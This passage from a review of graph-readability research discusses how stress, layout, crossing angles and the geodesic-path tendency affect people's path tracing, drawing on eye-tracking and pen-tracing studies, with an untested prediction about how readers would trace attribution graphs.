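In *Stress in Graph Drawings*, Mooney, Miller and colleagues next tested whether low stress helps people find paths. In a 2025 experiment, 36 people each looked at 27 of the drawings and said whether the shortest path was two, three, four or five hops long, or that they couldn't work it out. They were right more often when the stress was lower. Across the nine levels of stress, the correlation between average accuracy and the score was 0.97.

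That number comes from nine averages, which smooth out the differences between people and drawings, so it doesn't mean that stress almost completely determines whether a given reader succeeds. The correlation also fell from 0.94 in graphs with 10 nodes to 0.80 in graphs with 50. Mooney and colleagues expect the effect to weaken further in graphs much larger than 100 nodes.

Reducing stress should tend to improve the continuity of paths, for a geometric reason. Suppose all edges are 1 centimetre long and two nodes are four hops apart. If the drawing places them 4 centimetres apart, the four edges between them must lie in a straight line, because any bend would bring the ends closer together. Few graphs allow every pair to have such a path, but reducing stress brings the drawing closer to this arrangement.

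The experiment can't show that lower stress is why people did better, because other features changed with it. For example, drawings with less stress also tended to have fewer crossings. One set of nine 25-node drawings was unusually hard for its level of stress. In eight of them, an edge on the shortest path lay directly on top of another edge, and in five, a highlighted node sat on an edge that didn't connect to it. Mooney and colleagues acknowledge that any test of stress is partly a test of these visible flaws. In a separate experiment, 75 people chose the drawings they liked better, and most picked the one with less stress more than 80 percent of the time. They mostly explained their choices by things they could see, such as the space between nodes.

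### Errors over several hops

Response time is a misleading measure when people give up. Mooney and colleagues found that people spent longest on drawings with middling stress. They finished quickly with the clearest drawings because the task was easy, and apparently also with the worst, because they soon realised they couldn't do it. Yoghourdjian and colleagues found that, with six edges per node, larger graphs took people longer only when the researchers excluded trials that ended in "unsure". On those graphs, when there were 75 or more nodes, people were right only about one time in six, roughly what they would achieve by guessing. Pupil size and most measures of brain activity, which the researchers used as signs of mental effort, rose with difficulty at first and then fell.

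The 2002 equation predicts time, not errors, so it can't reveal such failures. Errors may matter more than speed to someone who needs every step of a path. Two hypothetical accuracy rates illustrate how errors accumulate along a path. If readers got each hop right 97 percent of the time, and errors on different hops were independent, they would get a five-hop path right about 86 percent of the time (0.97⁵). At 95 percent per hop, they would get a ten-hop path right about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

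The assumption that hops are independent is doubtful, because difficult hops probably cluster in difficult drawings. Suppose readers never slip in nine drawings out of ten, but get each hop right only 70 percent of the time in the tenth. The average is still 97 percent per hop, but over five hops readers would succeed in about 92 percent of drawings, not the 86 percent expected if hops were independent. Readers can also notice a dead end and go back, which would improve the result. Or they may lose track as the path gets longer, which would make later hops less reliable.

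Measured error rates don't show how accuracy changes with the number of hops. Mooney and colleagues included paths of two to five hops but reported accuracy by stress and graph size, not by number of hops. Combining results from different experiments doesn't show it either. In the first experiment by Xu and colleagues, people were wrong about 15 percent of the time on two-hop paths with straight edges. If those errors simply compounded, accuracy over four hops would be 0.845² = 0.71, but the students in the 2002 study were right 93 percent of the time on paths of three to five hops.

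The tasks explain some of the difference. To answer correctly that no two-hop path exists, a person has to rule out every neighbour of both nodes, so the number of hops understates the work. Layout also affects error rates. *An Eye Tracking Study into the Effects of Graph Layout* reported error rates of 0, 19 and 31 percent on the path task for three drawings, so a single error rate per hop would be unreliable even for paths of the same length. To measure how errors increase with path length, an experimenter would have to lengthen the path while keeping its turns, crossings and branches per hop the same, and record where each reader first went wrong.

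## How eye tracking records the reading of a diagram

Eye tracking records many times a second where a reader is looking. From these positions, researchers can infer whether the reader tried a wrong branch, got stuck at a crossing or checked the path twice, which response times and answers alone don't show. But they have to work out which nodes and edges the reader was looking at, and how they do this can change the result.

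### From camera images to fixations

Early eye trackers used large contact lenses or electrodes on the skin around the eye. Most modern ones use video cameras. Liu (2015) explains in *The Evaluation of Information Visualization Techniques Using Eye Tracking* that these trackers shine infrared light at the eye, which makes a bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to this reflection, so software can work out the direction of gaze from the two positions.

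Eyes differ, so researchers have to calibrate the software for each participant. The participant looks at marks in known positions while the camera records the pupil and the reflection. In a pilot experiment, Liu used 16 marks and repeated the calibration every three trials. The tracker then produces gaze points, each a position on the screen at one moment. Pohl, Schmitt and Diehl recorded 50 gaze points a second in *Comparing the Readability of Graph Layouts using Eyetracking and Task-oriented Analysis* (2009).

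A reader's gaze pauses on one spot (a fixation) and then jumps to another (a saccade). People take in most visual information during fixations, so researchers usually group gaze points into fixations before analysing them. In *Reading Strategies for Graph Visualizations that Wrap Around in Torus Topology*, Chen, Ngo and colleagues (2023) counted a cluster of gaze points as a fixation if it lasted at least 80 milliseconds and fitted in a box whose width and height added up to no more than 130 pixels.

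A looser limit could merge two brief looks at neighbouring nodes into one fixation, while a tighter limit could split one long look into two. Experiments with different settings can therefore produce different fixation counts even if people looked at the diagrams in the same way.

Some recordings are too incomplete to use. Chen and colleagues recorded 19 people but kept the data from only 13. In the other six recordings, the tracker failed to find either eye in too many samples.

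### What the measures mean

Researchers connect gaze points with a diagram by dividing it into areas of interest, regions that each stand for one object. They count a gaze point inside the area around node B as a look at B. Researchers can measure how soon someone first looked at B, how long they looked at it in total, how often they came back and which way they looked next.

Long fixations and revisits can each have more than one meaning. According to Liu, a long fixation can mean that someone found an object difficult to understand or that they found it engaging. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023) write in *GazeGraphVis* that people may return to part of a diagram because it is informative or because it is difficult. To use either measure as a sign of difficulty, a researcher needs other evidence, such as errors at the same place.

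### Why edges are hard to score

A node is compact, so it is easy to draw an area around it. An edge is only a few pixels wide, and a reader can see it without looking directly at it. In two of the three layouts that Pohl and colleagues tested, people looking for a path fixated almost only on nodes. More than 90 percent of their answers were correct, so they must have seen the edges without fixating on them.

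Yang and colleagues built GazeGraphVis, a program for analysing how people look at node-link diagrams. It extends the area of interest to 60 pixels around every node and edge, which was about 2 degrees of visual angle in their experiment. The extra width also allows for errors in the tracker's measurements. For a gaze point at (x, y) and a node at (p, q), the gaze point counts as a look at the node if:

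√[(x − p)² + (y − q)²] ≤ 60

For an edge, the program uses the equation of the straight line through its two nodes, Ax + By + C = 0. The gaze point counts as a look at the edge if:

|Ax + By + C| ÷ √(A² + B²) ≤ 60

One gaze point can satisfy the second rule for several edges. The table below shows the results of the rule for a gaze point at (500, 300) and four hypothetical edges.

| Edge | Runs from | Runs to | Distance under the rule (pixels) | Distance to the edge itself (pixels) |
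|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (300, 320) | (700, 320) | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | (300, 250) | (700, 250) | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | (400, 240) | (600, 440) | 28 | 28 |
| 4 | (900, 330) | (1200, 330) | 30 | 401 |

The gaze point counts as a look at all four edges. This is reasonable for the first three, because the reader could have been looking at any of them. The fourth is included by mistake, because the published formula measures the distance to an infinite line through each edge. It therefore counts edges that end far from the gaze point but would pass near it if extended. Measuring to the nearest point on the edge itself would fix this.

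Correcting the formula would not remove the overlap between edges that meet at a node. If two edges leave a node 30 degrees apart, someone looking exactly along one stays within 60 pixels of the other for the first 120 pixels. In one of the graphs Yang and colleagues analysed, the average edge was 189 pixels long, so nearly two thirds of an edge of that length would be ambiguous.

Narrower areas would overlap less but would miss more edges that people saw without looking directly at them. Yang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people searching a display can accurately perceive things within 5 degrees of the point they are looking at. On that basis, 60 pixels may already be too narrow.

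GazeGraphVis also records the direction of gaze after it leaves a node. It averages the directions of up to ten gaze points and sorts the result into one of 12 sectors, each 30 degrees wide. The nodes in these graphs have four edges on average, and two edges that leave a node at similar angles can fall in the same sector. In that case, the direction shows roughly where the reader looked next, but not which edge they followed.

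The order of fixations can help show which of several nearby edges someone is following. If they look at B, then halfway along the edge from B to C, then at C, they probably followed that edge. One of the five experts who evaluated GazeGraphVis similarly suggested analysing gaze along the paths of the graph.

### The GazeGraphVis experiment

Yang and colleagues recorded the eye movements of ten computer science students as they looked for shortest paths in 20 graphs. Each graph had 25 nodes and 50 edges, with more than one shortest path of three to five hops between two end nodes. The end nodes were side by side in half of the drawings and one above the other in the rest. Participants answered by clicking the nodes of the path in order.

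The researchers divided each trial into three stages. In the locating stage, participants moved their gaze from the centre of the screen to one of the end nodes. In the searching stage, they tried to get from one end node to the other, often several times. In the confirming stage, they clicked on their answer.

Participants looked at certain edges for a long time while confirming their answer, apparently because they were waiting for the cursor to catch up with their eyes. Without the division into stages, an analyst could mistake this for difficulty in following the edges. However, some participants kept searching after they started clicking, so the stages don't completely separate searching from confirming.

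Researchers often plot gaze as circles (fixations) joined by lines (saccades). Over a node-link diagram, this looks like a second diagram drawn on top of the first. GazeGraphVis instead uses a three-dimensional plot, with height representing time. The plots showed clear differences between participants. One followed a path steadily from end to end before trying another, while a second moved back and forth between the end nodes and took longer.

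Yang and colleagues used these plots to count how often five search tendencies appeared. One was the geodesic-path tendency, a preference for searching near the straight line between the end nodes (the evidence for it is in the next section). Two others were "consistency", which meant continuing to search in one direction, and "sparse to dense", which meant searching an emptier region before a crowded one.

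| Tendency | End nodes side by side | One end node above the other | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic path | 72% | 79% | 75.5% |
| Consistency | 66% | 70% | 68% |
| Left to right | 84% | 18% | 51% |
| Top to bottom | 22% | 84% | 53% |
| Sparse to dense | 49% | 49% | 49% |

The percentages overlap because one search can show several tendencies. For example, when the end nodes are side by side, someone who searches steadily from the left node to the right one also follows the geodesic line and keeps to one direction.

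Yang and colleagues partly attribute the tendency to search from left to right and top to bottom to reading habits. But left-to-right searches fell from 84 to 18 percent when one end node was above the other, so the position of the end nodes mattered more. Reading habits could still explain why people started on the left rather than the right. Testing that would require participants who read from right to left, but all ten in this study habitually read from left to right and top to bottom.

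The 49 percent for "sparse to dense" is hard to interpret without knowing how often someone who ignored crowding would search the emptier region first by chance. If that would happen about half the time, the result shows no preference.

In one recording, the six edges the participant looked at longest were all longer than average and closer to parallel with the geodesic line than most edges. Yang and colleagues suggest that such edges attract attention because they seem to lead quickly to the target. The scoring method could have produced part of this pattern, because a long edge has a larger area around it and so collects more gaze points even if people look at every part of the diagram equally.

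Another recording gives a stronger reason to combine gaze with clicks. A participant's answer included an edge between nodes D and F that didn't exist. The edge from F to J passed over D, and the participant had mistaken part of it for an edge ending at D.

### Finding the nodes, then working out how they are related

Yang and colleagues based their stages on the procedure of the experiment. In *Eye movements reveal distinct search and reasoning processes in comprehension*, Christof Körner (2011) asked whether people also separate the mental work into stages. He used hierarchical graphs, such as family trees and diagrams of folders on a computer. In one experiment people had to find two nodes, in another they had to work out how two nodes were related, and in a third they had to do both.

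People searched for the two nodes much as they search for objects in other displays, and the properties of the graph hardly affected this search. They usually worked out the relation between the nodes afterwards, in a separate stage that was affected by crossing lines. The process can therefore be described as three stages: finding one node, finding the other and working out how they are related.

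Fixations alone can't prove that the stages are separate, because a viewer could start working out the relation while still searching. Körner, Höfler and colleagues tested whether this happens in *Eye Movements Indicate the Temporal Organisation of Information Processing in Graph Comprehension* (2014), using eye movements to decide when to change the display.

In the first experiment, the researchers hid the graph once the participant had finished searching. Comprehension got much worse, which suggests that people still needed to see the lines. In the second, the researchers changed the relation between the two nodes at that point without telling the participant. If people had already worked out the relation, their answers should have matched the original graph, but most matched the changed one.

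This is better evidence than a record of fixations, because the researchers changed what people could see and measured the effect on their answers. But the results come from hierarchical graphs and from questions about two nodes. Someone tracing a path of several hops may alternate between finding a node and working out where its edges lead.

If crossings mostly affect the last stage, then in experiments that don't highlight the end nodes, the time spent finding those nodes could hide part of the effect of crossings.

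### Comparing layouts

Pohl and colleagues used eye tracking to find out why some layouts work better than others. Their 36 participants saw three random graphs, of 10, 15 and 20 nodes. Each graph appeared in a spring layout, a hierarchical layout (which places the nodes in layers) and an orthogonal layout (which draws edges as horizontal and vertical segments).

In one task, people had to name the nodes along any path between two given nodes. They answered correctly 93 percent of the time with the spring layout, 91 percent with the orthogonal layout and 58 percent with the hierarchical one.

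Pohl and colleagues combined all participants' fixations into heatmaps, which use colour to show where people looked most. With the hierarchical layout, many fixations fell on crossings, and the researchers concluded that crossings made the edges harder to follow. The error rates fit this explanation, but the combined heatmaps can't show whether participants who answered wrongly looked at crossings more than those who answered correctly. They also leave out the order of the fixations, so they can't show whether people switched edges at a crossing.

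The layouts also affected which path people chose. People chose the shortest path in 68 percent of cases with the spring layout, 40 percent with the hierarchical layout and 2 percent with the orthogonal one. The task did not require the shortest path, so longer paths were not mistakes. Pohl and colleagues think people ignored long edges in the orthogonal drawings, even when they offered a shorter route. They also found that people rarely looked at nodes near the margins, which they call a tunnel effect.

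The poor result for hierarchical layouts may not apply to every graph. The experiment used random graphs with no natural order, and Pohl and colleagues expected a hierarchical layout to do better when people follow a flow through a clearly layered graph. Attribution graphs are closer to that case because they lead from input tokens to an output.

Chen and colleagues studied wrapped layouts, in which an edge can leave the drawing on one side and continue from the opposite side. Wrapping can reduce clutter, but the reader has to work out where a cut edge continues. They compared an ordinary layout with three wrapped ones. One showed the drawing once, another added parts of copies around it, and the third repeated the whole drawing in a three-by-three grid. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that people followed edges and paths best with the ordinary layout and the three-by-three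 grid.

To find out why, the researchers counted "glances", in which the gaze jumps away and returns close to where it was. People made more glances with the single wrapped drawing than with the partial copies (p = 0.041). The difference from the full grid was not quite significant (p = 0.061). With the single drawing, they also moved more often between separate parts of the display, as they would if they were matching the two ends of a cut edge. With partial copies, they sometimes started from a copy of the start node whose path was cut off before it reached the target.

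These results plausibly explain the difference in performance, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the p-values make it look. Chen and colleagues searched the recordings for patterns and then tested those patterns on the same data. They also placed their areas of interest around clusters of fixations they had already seen, and counted movements between areas for one example graph. Testing whether the pattern holds would require new participants and graphs.

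### What gaze can't show

Studies that use gaze to infer thought rely on the eye-mind hypothesis, which holds that people are thinking about whatever they are looking at. Liu notes that researchers questioned it in the 1980s because people can attend to one place while looking at another, but argues that it is usually true when people study a picture in an experiment. The hypothesis is less reliable for edges, because people can trace a curve without moving their eyes.

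Even when people are attending to what they look at, their gaze doesn't show what they concluded. Suppose a reader of the seven-node graph looks at A, D, C and G in that order. There is no edge from D to C, so they may have switched edges at the crossing, or they may have followed A–D, given up on that route and looked at C to try another. Someone who looks at A, B, C and G has looked at every node on the shortest path, but may still have decided that the edge from B leads to E.

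One solution is to ask people to think aloud, but explaining each step takes time and can make them look back at the nodes they are naming, which changes the behaviour the experiment is meant to record. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Graph Perception in Immersive Environments*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had participants think aloud only in the practice tasks.

Researchers can also replay a recording of someone's gaze to that person after the trial and ask what they were doing at each point. This doesn't disturb the trial and could distinguish between the two explanations for the jump from D to C. Liu recommends combining eye tracking with interviews and self-reports. But people may forget what they were thinking or make up a sensible reason afterwards, and they can't report what they never noticed. Participants in the curve-tracing experiments, for example, were unaware that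 they were tracing.

Small samples make the results from all of these methods harder to generalise. Yang and colleagues had 10 participants, and Chen and colleagues had usable recordings from 13. Liu found that spatial reasoning ability significantly affected how well people read graphs, so a few unusually able participants could change the averages in groups this small. Pohl and colleagues had more participants but used only three graphs, which limits how far their results apply to other graphs.

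Zhang and colleagues extended the method to virtual reality, with 18 participants and three graphs of 50 to 75 nodes. Participants could walk around each graph, so one node could hide another, and the edge crossings they saw changed as they moved. They looked for shortest paths, the node with the most edges and the neighbours that two nodes shared. The researchers identified what participants were looking at by projecting a cone of nine rays into the scene instead of a single line of sight. They report that how people looked at a graph varied systematically with its structure.

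They also set out to test whether people's gaze differed between correct and incorrect answers. A reliable link could help researchers detect when a reader is struggling, but they would still need to find out which edge or node is causing the problem.

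## Which branch readers follow first

Readers usually know where the target is, because an experimenter has highlighted it or they found it before they started tracing. When they reach a node with several onward edges, they tend to start with the ones that head towards the target. Researchers call this the geodesic-path tendency, after the geodesic line, which is the straight line on the page between the start node and the target. It often leads readers to a path quickly, but they can overlook a shorter path that sets off in another direction.

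### Two eye-tracking studies

*Establishing Aesthetics based on Human Graph Reading Behavior* (Huang, 2013) describes two studies of how crossings slow people down. In the first, 12 postgraduates (after Huang excluded one who had traced with the mouse) looked for shortest paths in five pairs of hand-drawn diagrams. The graphs had 9 to 11 nodes and 13 to 15 edges. In each pair, one drawing had crossings on the shortest path and the other had none. People took 9.4 seconds on average with the crossed drawings and 7.8 seconds with the uncrossed ones.

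The eye-tracking videos suggested that the crossings themselves weren't the cause. Gaze passed smoothly over them, and the extra eye movements were mostly on edges outside the path. The crossed drawings also had more branch edges pointing towards the target. One participant described trying "the one close to the end node first" and sometimes reaching a dead end.

The number of edges at the starting point also seemed to matter. In one pair of drawings, people were slightly faster with eight crossings on the path than with none, although the difference was not significant. Most people began at the end node nearer the top or left, which had four edges in the uncrossed drawing and one in the crossed drawing.

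This study suggested the geodesic-path tendency but could not establish it, because Huang did not vary the direction of the branches separately from the crossings. Most of the edges also crossed at nearly right angles, which cause less trouble than sharp angles (see the next section).

In the second study reported in *An Eye Tracking Study into the Effects of Graph Layout*, 16 people searched three drawings of a graph with 20 nodes and 32 edges. In one drawing, the shortest path had three hops and lay far from the geodesic line, while a four-hop path ran closer to it. With the end nodes highlighted, 15 of the 16 searched the four-hop path first. Without highlighting, 12 did. Most people found the shortest path late in their search, and some never found it.

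| Position of the shortest path | Crossings on that path | Crossings in the whole drawing | Errors, end nodes highlighted | Errors, end nodes not highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the geodesic line | 0 | 3 | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| Near the geodesic line | 3 | 12 | 31.25% | 37.5% |
| Near the geodesic line | 3 | 37 | 0% | 12.5% |

The first row fits the tendency well, since three of the 16 people got it wrong even though the drawing had hardly any crossings. The second row doesn't fit, because the shortest path was near the geodesic line and should have been easy to find. Huang called the result surprising. People had spent most of their time in a part of that drawing with more crossings, and some said that a path of a few long edges was harder to see than one of many short edges. So whether readers find a path depends on more than its distance from the geodesic line.

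### Controlled tests

*A graph reading behavior* (Huang, Eades and Hong, 2009) tested the tendency in two controlled experiments. In the first, two separate paths joined the highlighted nodes. *Developing aesthetics for graph drawing based on eye tracking* (Huang, 2015) reports that people followed the path closer to the geodesic line 75 percent of the time. Choosing at random would have given about 50 percent.

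The second experiment measured how this tendency affects speed and accuracy. The researchers drew each graph twice, once with its dead-end branches pointing towards the target and once with them pointing away. People were slower and made more errors when the dead ends pointed towards the target. This is better evidence than the eye-tracking videos because the researchers changed the direction of the branches and kept the graph the same.

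Yang and colleagues later saw the tendency about as often as Huang and colleagues had in the first experiment, but Yang's team classified whole searches rather than choices between two paths.

Huang recommends placing paths between important nodes close to the geodesic line and moving irrelevant branches away from it. A designer can do this only after deciding which two nodes the reader will ask about. If the reader asks about a different pair, a branch that points away from the expected target may point straight at the new one.

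### Tracing with a pen

Dawson, Munzner and McGrenere (2015), in *A search-set model of path tracing in graphs*, studied the whole search, including where people started, when they gave up on a path and what they tried next. Twelve students searched 144 graphs, each with 75 nodes and 150 edges in a spring layout. They knew the shortest path had two, three or four hops, and had up to 90 seconds to find it. As they searched, they held a pen over each node they considered. The pen showed which node someone meant, even in dense parts of the drawing where gaze would be ambiguous, but it did not record nodes that people looked at without pointing.

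The students found 76 percent of the two-hop paths, 61 percent of the three-hop paths and 33 percent of the four-hop paths. The experiments in the earlier section on errors lacked this breakdown by path length. If errors had compounded at the two-hop rate, the students would have found 58 percent of the four-hop paths (0.762²), so each hop became harder as paths grew longer. But longer paths also had more branches, and the time limit may have cut off more of the long searches.

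Dawson and colleagues then reconstructed the paths people followed in 24 of the graphs. One researcher went through the pen records step by step, judging which nodes belonged to a deliberate attempt and which the pen had only passed over.

About 87 percent of the attempts started from one of the two end nodes. People often switched between the ends, even though they were told to search from the red node to the blue one. When a path failed, they usually went back to one of the ends, even if that meant retracing edges they had just followed. They rarely resumed from a promising node in the middle.

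Dawson and colleagues defined the geodesic-path tendency as taking, at every node, the edge closest to the straight line from that node to the target. People did this at every hop in 39 percent of the attempts, and at every hop except the first or last in another 26 percent. They began with the edge closest to that line in 60 percent of trials. Nodes had four edges on average, so a random choice would have picked it roughly a quarter of the time.

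The share of people who began with the closest edge varied between graphs from 17 to 92 percent, and it was well below half in six of the 24. The tendency was weaker when even the closest edge left at 90 degrees or more from the straight line to the target. People also seemed less likely to take the closest edge when it was much shorter than its neighbours and the target was far away, or when it ran past a nearby target.

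A straight path could also draw people away from the target. Huang and colleagues had held continuity constant in their controlled test and had conjectured that the geodesic-path tendency would override it. Dawson and colleagues observed that either could override the other. In one graph, the answer was a two-hop path that turned at its middle node. Three people followed the first edge and then continued straight along another edge instead of turning, and only one of them noticed the answer soon afterwards. The three may have seen the two aligned edges as a single line and not considered the node between them.

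The 12 people searched different nodes but mostly the same region. On average, all 12 pointed at only 6 percent of the nodes that anyone pointed at in a given graph. About 93 percent of the pointing fell inside the smallest convex shape that enclosed the end nodes and their neighbours. That figure would be more informative with the size of the shape, since a shape that covered most of the drawing would contain most of the pointing even if people pointed at random.

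### The search-set rules

Dawson and colleagues turned these observations into a model that predicts the search set, meaning the paths that a group of readers is likely to follow before finding the shortest one. In the supplement to the paper, *A Search Set Model of Path Tracing in Graphs*, they sort the edges at each end node by their angle from the straight line to the other end node:

| Group | Angle from the straight line |
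|---|---|
| Directly towards | 0–50° |
| Towards | 50–100° |
| Away | 100–165° |
| Directly away | 165–180° |

The second group extends beyond a right angle because people judge angles imprecisely. The model then works as follows:

1. From both end nodes, take every edge in the "directly towards" group.
2. From the node each edge reaches, keep taking the edge closest to the straight line to the other end node. If two edges are about equally close, follow both.
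3. Add every path to the search set, including each partial path along the way.
4. When the group is finished, check whether the model has found the shortest path from both ends. If it hasn't, repeat with the next group.

If the model runs out of first edges, it returns to the earlier groups and tries other second edges. It stops following a path when it reaches the target, revisits a node on that path, goes past the target, or has taken one hop fewer than the shortest path requires. In the last two cases, it may take one more hop if the next edge continues almost straight ahead or heads directly towards the target.

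The model's hop limit is based on the exact length of each shortest path, which readers usually don't know. The students knew only that no answer had more than four hops.

### The rules applied to the seven-node graph

In the seven-node graph from the first section, the shortest path from A to G is A–B–C–G. Suppose A is at (0, 0) and G at (8, 0). B, E and F are in the top row at (2, 1), (4, 1) and (6, 1), while D and C are in the bottom row at (2, −1) and (4, −1).

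All four edges at A and G are within 50 degrees of the line between the two nodes, so the model tries all four in its first round.

| Start | First edge and its angle | Next edges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A–B, 27° | B–E, then E–F | Stops at F |
| A | A–D, 27° | D–E, then E–F | Stops at F |
| G | G–C, 14° | C–B, then B–A | Finds the shortest path |
| G | G–F, 27° | F–E, then E–B | Stops at B |

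The search from A fails at B. The edge from B to E is 9 degrees off the straight line to G, while the edge from B to C is 36 degrees off, so the model goes to E. At E, it has taken two hops, one fewer than the shortest path needs, and would normally stop. The edge to F points almost straight at G, so the model takes one more hop and then stops.

The search from G succeeds because only one edge leads onward from C. The model must still find the path starting from A, and neither end node has any more edges to try, so it goes back to the first edges and checks other second edges, including B–C. From C, the edge to G points directly at the target and completes the path.

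The rules therefore predict that people who start at A will probably try the route through E before the one through C. People who start at G may find the answer on their first attempt. Huang's first study suggests that most people would start at A, because it is on the left.

The prediction changes if C moves up to (4, 1) and E and F move down to (4, −1) and (6, −1). The edge from B to C is then the one 9 degrees off the line, and the model finds the shortest path from both ends in the first round. The move also removes the crossing, so if real readers were faster with the second drawing, this comparison alone wouldn't show which change helped.

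### How well the rules predict searches

The rules predicted well which nodes people would consider. On average, 87 percent of the pointing in a graph fell within the predicted search set, and 86 percent of the predicted nodes were pointed at by at least one person. The researchers tried dozens of other angle limits, and small changes made little difference to the fit.

The second figure is easier to achieve than it sounds, because only one of the 12 people had to point at a node. Both figures include the 24 graphs that the researchers used to devise the rules. Neither measures the order in which people searched, so the results support the model's account of where people look more than its account of what they try first.

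Dawson and colleagues ran a harder test on the other 120 graphs, to see whether the search set could predict how difficult a graph would be. They added features to a regression in stages, much as Ware and colleagues had done in 2002. The table shows how much of the variance between graphs each stage explained.

| Features in the regression | Response time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Length, continuity and crossings of the shortest path | 75.2% | 54.5% |
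| Adding places where an edge passes over a node on that path | 77.2% | 57.8% |
| Adding crossings on all paths in the search set | 79.0% | 61.4% |

The search set explained only another 1.8 percentage points for time and 3.7 points for errors, but it made some of the other features redundant. In the final equation for response time, only path length, continuity and search-set crossings still contributed significantly. For errors, path length dropped out as well, leaving continuity and search-set crossings with about equal weight. This suggests that the paths people try on the way to an answer affect whether they get it right, and that the length of the correct path matters less once those attempts are taken into account.

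The total number of crossings in the drawing had almost no relation to time or errors. Dawson and colleagues suggest this is because people searched only part of each graph. In a smaller graph, they might search nearly everything, and the total would then predict difficulty better. Features of the whole drawing did predict difficulty in the experiment by Yoghourdjian and colleagues, but their graphs varied in size, while those used by Dawson and colleagues were all the same size.

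Search-set crossings also mix clutter with the amount of searching. The measure adds up the crossings on every predicted path, and because the paths overlap, it can count one crossing several times. It averaged 380 per graph, although the drawings averaged only 305 crossings. A graph can therefore score high because readers have many paths to try, even if each path is fairly clear. Counting the paths separately from the crossings on them would show which matters more.

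### When heading for the target works

Trying every route is slow. If each node has four edges, a reader starting from one end has up to 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 three-hop routes to check. First trying the edges that head toward the target is a sensible shortcut when nodes closer to the target on the page are usually fewer hops from it.

Spring layouts encourage this by pulling joined nodes together. Mooney and colleagues reported that people find paths more accurately in low-stress drawings. This is consistent with the explanation, but it doesn't show that the geodesic-path tendency caused the improvement.

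People seem to use a similar shortcut when they walk. MIT's *Pointiest Path* describes an analysis in which pedestrians chose routes that pointed more directly at their destination, even when those routes were slightly longer. Choosing this way takes less mental effort than working out the shortest route, and it adds only a little walking. In a shortest-path task, the same habit can mislead readers because path length is measured in hops, so the correct path can look like a long detour.

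The tendency to try edges pointing at the target first failed in the drawing where 15 of 16 people began with the wrong path. The correct path took three hops around the outside, while the path nearer the geodesic line took four. The tendency can also fail in a layout that ignores the edges. If a designer arranges the nodes alphabetically around a circle, for example, a node's position doesn't indicate how many hops it is from the target. Readers would probably still try the edges pointing at the target first, but this wouldn't improve their chance of finding the shortest path.

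### What this predicts for attribution graphs

The following inference about attribution graphs is untested. Suppose a designer puts the prompt's tokens in order along the bottom of the page, places each feature above its token at a height set by its layer in the model, and puts the output at the top right. A feature's position then shows its token and layer, but not how much it affects the output or how many hops away the output is.

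Edges in this layout lead upwards through the layers and never to the left, because these models compute each position only from that token and the ones before it. Every onward edge is therefore within 90 degrees of the straight line to the output and would fall into one of the first two groups of the search-set model. Few edges would obviously lead the wrong way, so direction would narrow a reader's search less than it does in a spring layout.

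Readers may still favour edges close to the straight line between a path's start and end. In the Dallas prompt, "capital" comes five words before "Dallas", so the line from "capital" to the output runs diagonally over the words between them. One path might climb through several features above "capital" before crossing to the right, while another might stay close to the diagonal. If readers follow the geodesic-path tendency, they will search the diagonal path first, even if the other contributes more to the output. A reader who finds a plausible path near the line may have little reason to keep looking without a rule such as "fewest hops" to check it against.

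This prediction could be wrong because readers of attribution graphs, unlike the participants, can choose a branch by its label or by the estimated strength of its edge. Either might matter more than the branch's direction. Dawson and colleagues derived their search-set model from spring layouts alone, and they expect different families of layout to need their own versions.

Researchers could test the prediction by drawing the same attribution graph twice, with the strongest path close to the geodesic line in one drawing and far from it in the other. If readers named a different main path in each drawing, the layout would be affecting their account of the model. The experiment could also compare readers tracing forwards from a token with readers tracing backwards from the output, since in the seven-node graph the rules led to the shortest path sooner from G than from A.

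## How nearby and crossing edges cause tracing errors

Clutter in a diagram can lead to three different mistakes. A reader can lose the edge they are following and continue along another one. They can see an edge that doesn't exist, usually because a line passes under a node. Or they can miss an edge that does exist because other lines lie too close to it. Preventing one mistake can cause another. For example, moving a node to remove a crossing may place the node on top of an unrelated edge.

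### Losing the line at a crossing

At a crossing, a reader can go straight on or turn either way onto the other edge. If the edges cross at right angles, both wrong turns are 90 degrees, and good continuation keeps the reader on the correct edge. If they cross at 10 degrees, one wrong turn is only 10 degrees, so both edges look like smooth continuations.

Edges that cross at a shallow angle also stay close together for longer. Suppose a reader can easily tell two lines apart once they are 2 millimetres apart. The stretch over which the lines are closer than that is:

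length = 2 × 2 mm ÷ sin(crossing angle)

This gives a stretch of 4 millimetres for a right angle, 8 for 30 degrees and 23 for 10 degrees. In the growth-cone model, attention has to move along the whole stretch in small steps.

*Larger crossing angles make graphs easier to read* describes another reason, which Ware and colleagues suggested. Neurons in the visual system respond best to lines at particular angles but also respond to lines at similar angles, so two lines at nearly the same angle excite many of the same neurons.

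Huang tested the effect of crossing angle with three drawings of a graph with 32 nodes and 43 edges. The part of the graph containing the shortest path looked the same in all three. Huang rearranged the rest so that other edges did not cross the path, crossed it at nearly 90 degrees, or crossed it at shallow angles. Sixteen people looked for the path with the end nodes highlighted and again without.

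| Crossings on the path | Time, end nodes highlighted | Time, end nodes not highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.81 s | 9.54 s |
| Nearly right-angled | 14.74 s | 16.28 s |
| Shallow | 29.41 s | 33.58 s |

When edges crossed at small angles, people moved their eyes slowly and often looked back and forth around the crossings, apparently unsure which way to go. One participant said that when the angle is small, "you have to be careful when following the link".

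Nobody gave a wrong answer about the path in any of these drawings. People were told to be quick without sacrificing accuracy, and they seem to have taken more time over the shallow crossings to avoid mistakes. But 16 correct answers per drawing can't rule out occasional errors. If each reader had a one-in-ten chance of answering wrongly, all 16 would still answer correctly about 19 percent of the time (0.9¹⁶).

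The delay from nearly right-angled crossings is harder to explain. They added about 8 seconds with the end nodes highlighted and about 7 without, although people's gaze had passed smoothly over similar crossings in Huang's earlier study. Rearranging the rest of the graph may have caused part of the delay, since it could also have changed which branches pointed towards the target.

### A controlled test of crossing angle

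*Larger crossing angles make graphs easier to read* describes an experiment that used paths without branches. Twenty-two people counted the edges of a path crossed by parallel lines. Huang and Huang report in *Exploring the Relative Importance of Crossing Number and Crossing Angle* that the experiment used 16 paths, each four to seven edges long. Each path appeared in seven versions, one without crossings and six with crossings at different angles up to 90 degrees. The path kept the same shape in every version, so only the crossing lines changed.

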